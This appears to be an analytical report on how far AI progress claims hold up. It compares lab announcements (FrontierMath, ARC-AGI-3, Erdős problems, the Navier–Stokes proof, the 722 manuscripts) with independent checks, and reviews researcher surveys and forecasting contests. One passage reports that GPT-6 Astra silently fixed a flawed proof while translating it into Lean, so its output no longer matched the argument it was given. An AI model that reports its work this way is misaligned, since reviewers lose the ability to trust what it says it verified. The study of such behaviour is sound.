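Four months of data are not enough to support that conclusion. On the benchmark trend, the horizon should have roughly doubled in that time. The agents' 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours puts their 50% horizon at perhaps two and a half hours. Together with their 80% horizon of 16 minutes, this gives a success curve with a β of roughly 0.43, about as flat as the one METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. On a curve this flat, the horizon doubles when success on 16-minute tasks rises from 80% to 86%. A small change in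 which tasks researchers give the agents could therefore hide all of the expected growth.

OpenAI's researchers are likely to hand over messier tasks as the agents improve, because people give harder work to an assistant that has done well. If they did, the success rate would stay level while the agents got better. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed. OpenAI could do the same with its own records by saving a few hundred tasks from January, with the files as they were then, and giving them to each new model.

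Naam's argument about the agents' present level is stronger, because benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real research. His adjustment for bad tasks makes the agents look better, which works against his argument. An agent that fails one time in five on a 15-minute task is far from able to replace a researcher.

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save a researcher a good deal of time. If it succeeds on 46% of tasks that take the researcher three hours, and the researcher spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the failures by hand, the average time per task is 107 minutes, and the work goes 1.7 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the average is 157 minutes, and the work goes only 15% faster.

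## Single announcements and what independent checks found

### Why companies announce their results

A company that publishes a discovery also gives it to its rivals, so it needs a reason to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues collected several from economic research on corporate science. Good papers serve as advertising, and they impress investors and help with recruiting because they suggest that the staff know much more than they have written down. Publishing can also stop a competitor from patenting an idea, since patent offices do not grant patents on ideas that are already public. A company may even publish to help others move first because it would rather follow them.

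None of these purposes requires outsiders to be able to repeat the work. In a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, 81% of the purely academic teams had released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues' statistical fit implies that about 49% of purely company teams had done so.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about fluids. Its stated reason, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), was that it was important to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress". The Next Web pointed out that this message also had commercial value, because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market. OpenAI may well have meant what it wrote, but results that a company picks to show fast progress are a biased sample of its progress.

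### How selection changes the apparent pace

Suppose a company's new model is exactly as good as its rival's. The company runs both on ten benchmarks, and chance shifts the gap between their scores on each one, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The average gap over all ten will be close to zero, but the new model will on average be about 4.6 points ahead on its best benchmark of the ten. The company can lead its announcement with that result, and every score it publishes would still be accurate.

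Selective announcement can also make progress look steadier than it is. Labs seldom announce a model that fails to beat their current one, so nearly every model the public sees is better than the last.

The harness gives a company more room to choose. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each problem in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts is:

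1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ = 0.68

This model would therefore score 68% on a harness that allows four attempts and can detect a correct answer, but 25% on one that allows a single attempt. Comparing last year's model on one attempt with this year's on four would show a large improvement even if the two models were identical.

Companies can also leave out their failures. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results that it credited to an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog about AI, took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. If nine attempts in ten had failed, each solution would have cost up to $20,000.

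Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found another omission. According to Scientific American, two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had claimed there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The model had still solved the problems, but people had done part of the work more recently than OpenAI's wording suggested.

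### Tests with hidden answers

A company has the least control over a result when outsiders set the test and keep the answers secret. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 passed a test of this kind in 2020 at CASP14, a protein-structure prediction contest. The organisers scored each predicted shape from 0 to 100 by how many of the protein's building blocks were close to their measured positions. They considered a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory measurement, and AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. However, the contest mostly tested predictions for single protein chains, so it could not show how useful the program would be for finding drugs.

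The International Mathematical Olympiad also uses new problems, but an expert has to read each proof and award up to seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42. The contest's graders marked Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to mark its proofs independently, and published its score once all three agreed.

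The choice of graders mattered because the cutoff for a gold medal that year was exactly 35, so a grader who took off one point would have turned gold into silver. OpenAI also published its proofs, and no serious gap in them has come to light, so its score is probably right, though Google's is better supported.

Neither company had released the model it used. MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich, gave the same problems to publicly available models. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. In July 2025, public models and company announcements were both good evidence of what AI could do, but they supported very different conclusions.

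Mathematicians tried to extend this kind of test to research in February 2026. For a challenge called First Proof, they set ten problems from their own work and encrypted the answers to prevent copying. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Long proofs are still hard to mark, however. Scientific American reported that once the organisers had released the answers, experts quickly began to question several solutions that had looked credible.

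### Outside tests of o3 and GPT-6 Astra

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its new reasoning model, had solved about 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after the announcement. For four months, the only evidence for the score was a chart from OpenAI.

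OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, tested the model and found that it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's own higher score might have come from a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. Epoch used a version of the benchmark with 290 problems, and the earlier version had 180.

A second test points to the model and its computing budget as the main explanation. OpenAI had announced an expensive version of o3 and released a cheaper one, and the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both. The early version, tested in December, scored 87.5% at the more expensive of two settings. The released version scored 53% at medium effort. Because the foundation ran both tests itself, OpenAI could not have inflated the first score by misreporting it.

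François Chollet, then a programmer at Google, began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test how well programs handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two editions, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win.

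No frontier model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it does not depend on who made the model. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's software to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

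The scoring rule magnifies small differences in play. As the foundation set it out at the launch, a player's score on a completed level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a good human player:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that completed every level but used 26% more actions than the human would score 63%. Better memory could close most of that gap by keeping the model from repeating moves. A model could also score 63% by playing perfectly on some levels and failing the rest, so the total score does not show which kind of help the harness gave.

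Both of Astra's scores are real. The 99.9% is relevant to a customer who would use OpenAI's software anyway, while the 62.7% is a better measure of progress. A chart from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 99.9% would show a rise of 70 points in 41 days, but 37 of those points would come from the change of harness. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not calling Astra artificial general intelligence.

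### Credit for ten Erdős problems and an enzyme

Outsiders can sometimes correct a claim without running the model. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers. The timeline *AI and Math State of the Art* quotes Bloom calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". OpenAI's researchers then deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

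GPT-5 was still useful, since it found papers that Bloom had missed. But Weil had claimed that it produced new proofs, which is harder than finding forgotten ones and takes a very different ability.

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is also about credit and is harder to settle. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) reported the company's claim on 23 September. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

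Claude might have supplied an important last step, or it might mainly have put together what the group already knew. Each side has an interest in the answer, so neither account is an independent check. A fair test would be to give Claude the same starting material without the group's findings and see whether it reached the same result. The enzyme system may be new and important whichever side is right, but a forecaster needs to know how much of the discovery Claude made.

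### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that the equations do allow this.

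OpenAI's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone.

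GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI described the result on a press call without publishing the proof, then released a paper and the Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published claim was narrower than the announced one. The proof includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

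Anyone can run the Lean code, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's claim that it passes. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person has to check that this statement accurately expresses the original problem and that the code follows the argument in the written paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that translating a proof into Lean often does not preserve the original argument. In a school-level example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra silently corrected the error and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

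OpenAI's paper has a less obvious mismatch. One of its lemmas estimates the size of a function's first m derivatives from m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. The written argument relies on this sum over pairs of whole numbers k being finite:

Σ 1 / (1 + |k|)³

The sum is finite because the number of pairs at distance r from zero grows roughly in proportion to r, so their total contribution shrinks like 1/r². The Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power, which converges faster but requires one more derivative, so the Lean lemma is weaker than the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found other differences, including an estimate proved by different arguments in the two versions.

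They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years in which other mathematicians come to accept the result, according to TVP World. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

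How much of the work was the model's own is less certain, and Lean cannot settle it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products had helped to train its models. The rumour may also have helped by giving OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on these problems that week.

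On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, a question mathematicians had also been trying to settle for decades. When the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* described the work, part of the computation behind it was still missing from the published files, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

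In October OpenAI announced its next Millennium claim, a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. Outsiders assessed this claim sooner than the Navier–Stokes one, although OpenAI had chosen them.

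### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. The model may have solved more, since OpenAI released only results that it considered significant. The October release is still far more informative than the ten results in August, when nobody outside OpenAI knew how many problems the model had tried.

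A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, bringing the total withdrawn or revised to 17, or 2.4% of the 722. This counts only early corrections, so the true error rate could be much higher. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

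By the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 results had no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Human readers will take much longer. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered only seven relevant, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop". Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he read cited other people's work better than earlier ones had.

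News reports also disagreed about whether outsiders had approved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group had confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more likely right, because OpenAI says it consulted the group about how to release the work.

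OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. It has not published the prompts or released the model, so nobody can test this. According to Engadget, Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until people can reproduce them. How the papers were produced matters as much for judging the pace of AI as whether the theorems are true, because a model that solves a research problem from a single prompt is much more advanced than one that needs experts to guide it through many attempts.

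### Whether corrected claims came true later

The table orders the cases by how much control outsiders had over the check. The Olympiad and OpenAI's mathematics have two entries each because outsiders checked their parts differently.

| Claim | Strongest check | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Blind contest that outsiders set and scored | Held up |
| Google DeepMind at the 2025 Olympiad | New problems, marked by the contest's graders | Held up |
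| OpenAI at the 2025 Olympiad | New problems, marked by graders OpenAI chose | Probably right |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Outsiders ran the model | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Outsiders ran the released model | About 10%, against 25% announced |
| GPT-5 on ten Erdős problems | An outsider compared the answers with existing papers | Wrong: the solutions were not new |
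| Navier–Stokes | Lean, and outsiders who compared the code with the paper | Theorem probably true; written proof and credit unsettled |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, 14 revised, most of the rest unchecked |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | No independent check, only a rival account | Credit disputed |

A publicly available model matched OpenAI's o3 claim fairly soon. In August 2025, Epoch tested GPT-5 on the same part of FrontierMath and got 24.8%. GPT-5 was released 230 days after OpenAI announced about that score for o3. On the first ARC-AGI test, the delay was about a year. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in December 2025 at about $12 a task, whereas the foundation had estimated about $4,500 a task for the early o3.

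Weil's Erdős claim was false when he made it, but AI soon began to do what he had described. Less than three months later, in January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved problem 728 on Bloom's list more or less on its own, and nobody then knew of an earlier solution. OpenAI matched the claim of ten new solutions in August 2026, about nine months after Weil's post. Its ten results were mostly harder and had Lean proofs, though experts disputed how original two of them were.

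Infobae still described the three manuscripts as withdrawn on 29 November. Nobody has shown that Claude could have found the enzyme system without the Copenhagen group's findings, so there is no date for that ability either.

A forecaster can therefore often treat an exaggerated claim about AI and mathematics as premature. If every claim were eight months early, the correction would move each date on a chart eight months later and leave the rate of progress unchanged. The rate would be wrong only if the delay between claim and achievement were growing or shrinking, and two or three examples are too few to show that.

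This pattern may not extend to other fields. Models improved so quickly at mathematics in 2025 and 2026 that almost any exaggerated claim about their progress had a good chance of coming true within a year. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of them the next year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Chemists have to make and test a crystal to find out whether it is useful, which takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean.

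Four of the seven cases involve mathematics, and OpenAI made or shared in five of the claims. Each case is well known because the result was important or disputed. Routine announcements that held up and minor exaggerations that nobody checked attract little attention, so these cases cannot show what share of announcements hold up.

Even a random sample of seven announcements would be too small to show much. If four held up, the 95% interval for the share of all announcements that hold up would run from 18% to 90%. A random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts would be a better place to start. If referees read 60 and found serious errors in six, the share of the whole collection with serious errors would likely be between about 4% and 20%. Buzzard read 30, but he chose them by subject and was judging whether they mattered to his field.

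## Surveys and forecasting contests compared with what happened

Researchers have answered surveys about the future of AI since the early 1970s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show how well people close to the field judged its pace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) repeats the usual summary that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The best-known forecasting contests support this, but forecasts about jobs and forecasts by the people who run the laboratories have often predicted faster change than occurred.

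### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

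Other respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

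The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. It then moved by 13 years in about 14 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. (In August 2022, Grace, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, put that year's figure at 2059. Her team later cleaned the data and got 2060.)

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take part in its survey, and 2,052 replied. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. The 2042 estimate therefore reflects what researchers thought when reasoning models were only just appearing, and is a poor guide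 to what they think now.

The 2023 survey also asked about particular tasks, and those forecasts changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. A task forecast in 2022 to be ten years away was therefore about eight years away in the 2023 forecast. That cut the remaining time by a fifth, compared with more than a third for HLMI. Researchers seem to have changed their general expectations of AI more than their forecasts for specific tasks.

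### Why one question gives dates decades apart

In 2024 the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation were 56 years apart, and the gap has been more than half a century in every survey. The two ought to arrive at about the same time, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left.

Grace and her colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably pick a later date. Respondents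 most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), which is close to their own work and is where AI has since improved fastest. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, or assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not.

The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the others estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away (2057), and the second put it 17 years away (2040). This 17-year gap is larger than the well-known drop from one survey to the next.

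A respondent with no firm view might give chances of 10%, 30% and 70% for the three periods. A straight line between the last two answers crosses 50% at 35 years, a date the respondent never had to think about. The same person might well say 20 years if asked directly when the chance would reach 50%. AI Impacts gives the two versions of the question equal weight, so the trend from survey to survey is more reliable than any of the dates.

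AI Impacts calculates the published year by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2045 and another gives it 10%, the combined date is 2045, though neither gave it a 50% chance by that year. Many of the original answers are also round numbers. In 2016 the median answers for full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

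*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' own site, pools the questions about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes what the researchers said much better than the single date of 2047 does.

Other surveys use an easier standard and get earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 about when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by some date between 2040 and 2050. The AI Impacts date of 2042 falls inside that range, which experts gave more than a decade earlier for an easier standard.

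In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews's definition leaves out physical work and cost, which are both part of the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Because of that difference and the very small sample, the survey is weak evidence of how far opinion has moved since 2024.

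### Changed minds or changed samples

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey, so its forecast date could move even if no individual changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, checked for this with a survey they ran in late 2019. They contacted researchers with papers at two conferences and recontacted the 352 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016.

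The new respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers by the same method and got 2058, so the field's overall forecast had hardly changed. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match across both surveys, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that 14-year shift could be chance, but it gives no sign that individuals were expecting HLMI sooner.

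The two groups also answered different questions. The 49 answered the original question, which asked about every task. New respondents were asked when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is easier to reach, so it should have produced an earlier date, but it didn't. Either the respondents paid little attention to the details, or researchers in the field had come to expect a later date and the easier threshold offset the change.

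The 2019 respondents expected some nearer milestones much earlier than the 2016 respondents had. For example, they expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 rather than 2059. The dates for some tasks moved a great deal in 2019 while the HLMI date did not, and the reverse happened in 2023. Researchers evidently do not arrive at a date for HLMI by combining their forecasts for individual tasks.

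Nobody has published the same kind of comparison for the large shift between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts drew its 2023 respondents from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, but found that this made little difference. The mix of countries can't explain much either. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so even if their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the date would have moved by only about two years. Opinion in the field must have changed, though some of the change may have come from newcomers with different expectations, since half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less.

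All of these surveys leave out people who might know more. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at frontier laboratories, because those laboratories now publish less at the conferences from which it takes names. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

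### Forecasting contests

Contests are easier to grade than surveys because each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores that would be published on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

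Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected accuracy on the MATH benchmark to rise from about 7% to 12.7%. It reached 50.3%, close to what they had forecast for 2025. Google announced the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline, so the forecasts would have been much closer if the contest had ended a day earlier.

The forecasters did well on the two benchmarks that used images. Models improved slightly more than expected at recognising actions in short videos, and less than expected at classifying pictures altered to cause errors. The forecasters had underestimated the coming progress in large language models more than progress in AI generally.

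The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit group, ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests on politics and economics. FRI later checked their forecasts for MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given the four results that occurred chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, respectively. The experts had given them 21.4%, 25.0%, 43.5% and 8.6%.

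| Forecast | Question | Expected | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Best published score by the deadline |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Same |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Recognising actions in video by June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Same |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Classifying altered pictures by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Same |
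| FRI tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Gold-level score on that year's problems |
| FRI expert panel | Best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | about 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | METR's published estimate |

If the four questions in FRI's tournament had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied about a one in 500 chance that all four events would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts about one in 32,000. But better language models made all four events more likely, so the questions were not independent, and the forecasters' four errors came from one large mistake.

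Few people foresaw that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In late 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction and who expected faster progress than Christiano did, gave it at least 16%.

FRI now runs a standing panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's forecast of a 3.4-hour 80% time horizon by the end of the year looks too low. This horizon is the length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time. It had nearly reached the forecast with seven months to go, and Naam's figure of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview would already put it past the forecast. If the horizon kept doubling every 130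 days, it would reach roughly ten hours by the end of the year. But METR has since replaced the tasks behind its estimates. If FRI used only the old series, and METR added nothing more to it, the forecast could end up looking almost perfect.

The rule matters even more for questions that have no agreed measure. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel which of several scenarios AI would most resemble in 2030, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. A discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records the correction that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario. This could mean that the expert sees a 23% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, or that the expert is certain progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to judge it rapid.

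The forecasts for advanced mathematics may have missed by the most. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents expected AI to be able to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years (2045) and to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems in 27 years (2050). AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it within a year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof probably meets that test, which would make the second forecast about 24 years too late. Under the Clay Institute's rules, nobody could call the problem solved before late 2028.

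FRI's panel expected faster progress, but its members disagreed widely. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### Dates that passed too soon

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the laboratory xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. At the end of 2025, the best models METR had tested completed tasks that take people five or six hours about half the time, and no measure of ordinary work suggested that AI was close to the level Musk had predicted.

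In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026, eight months after the six-month period ended. Amodei was right about the direction, but that figure doesn't show that even Anthropic had reached 90% by then.

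*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted scores and dates for the months ahead. The group later estimated that events had moved at about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, they would be two to three months behind the scenario after nine months. One miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% in August. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may have made 85% nearly unreachable without cheating.

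*AI 2027* is a scenario, though many readers treated it as a forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median date for AGI of around 2031. Progress a quarter to a third slower than in *AI 2027* is still very fast by the standard of the AI Impacts surveys.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, even though models improved a great deal in those months. For the question to close, a single system has to do well on school mathematics questions and a test of pronouns, explore the whole first level of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a version of the Turing test modelled on a contest that has not been held for years. Forecasters are therefore predicting when the question will close as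 well as when the ability will exist, and they may have moved the date later because they decided that nobody would bother to run all four tests on one system.

### Benchmarks, jobs and AGI

Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, but they have since adjusted. Epoch AI compared a set of predictions about 2025 with what happened and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. The two groups agree fairly closely about next year's scores but disagree about whether those scores will lead to automated research and a transformed economy. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore doesn't show which group is right about when HLMI will arrive.

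Economic forecasts have gone wrong in both directions. The same group of forecasters underestimated the leading laboratories' combined revenue, which came to nearly twice their median estimate. Forecasts about jobs have tended to expect change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists have other duties, and hospitals ordered more scans.

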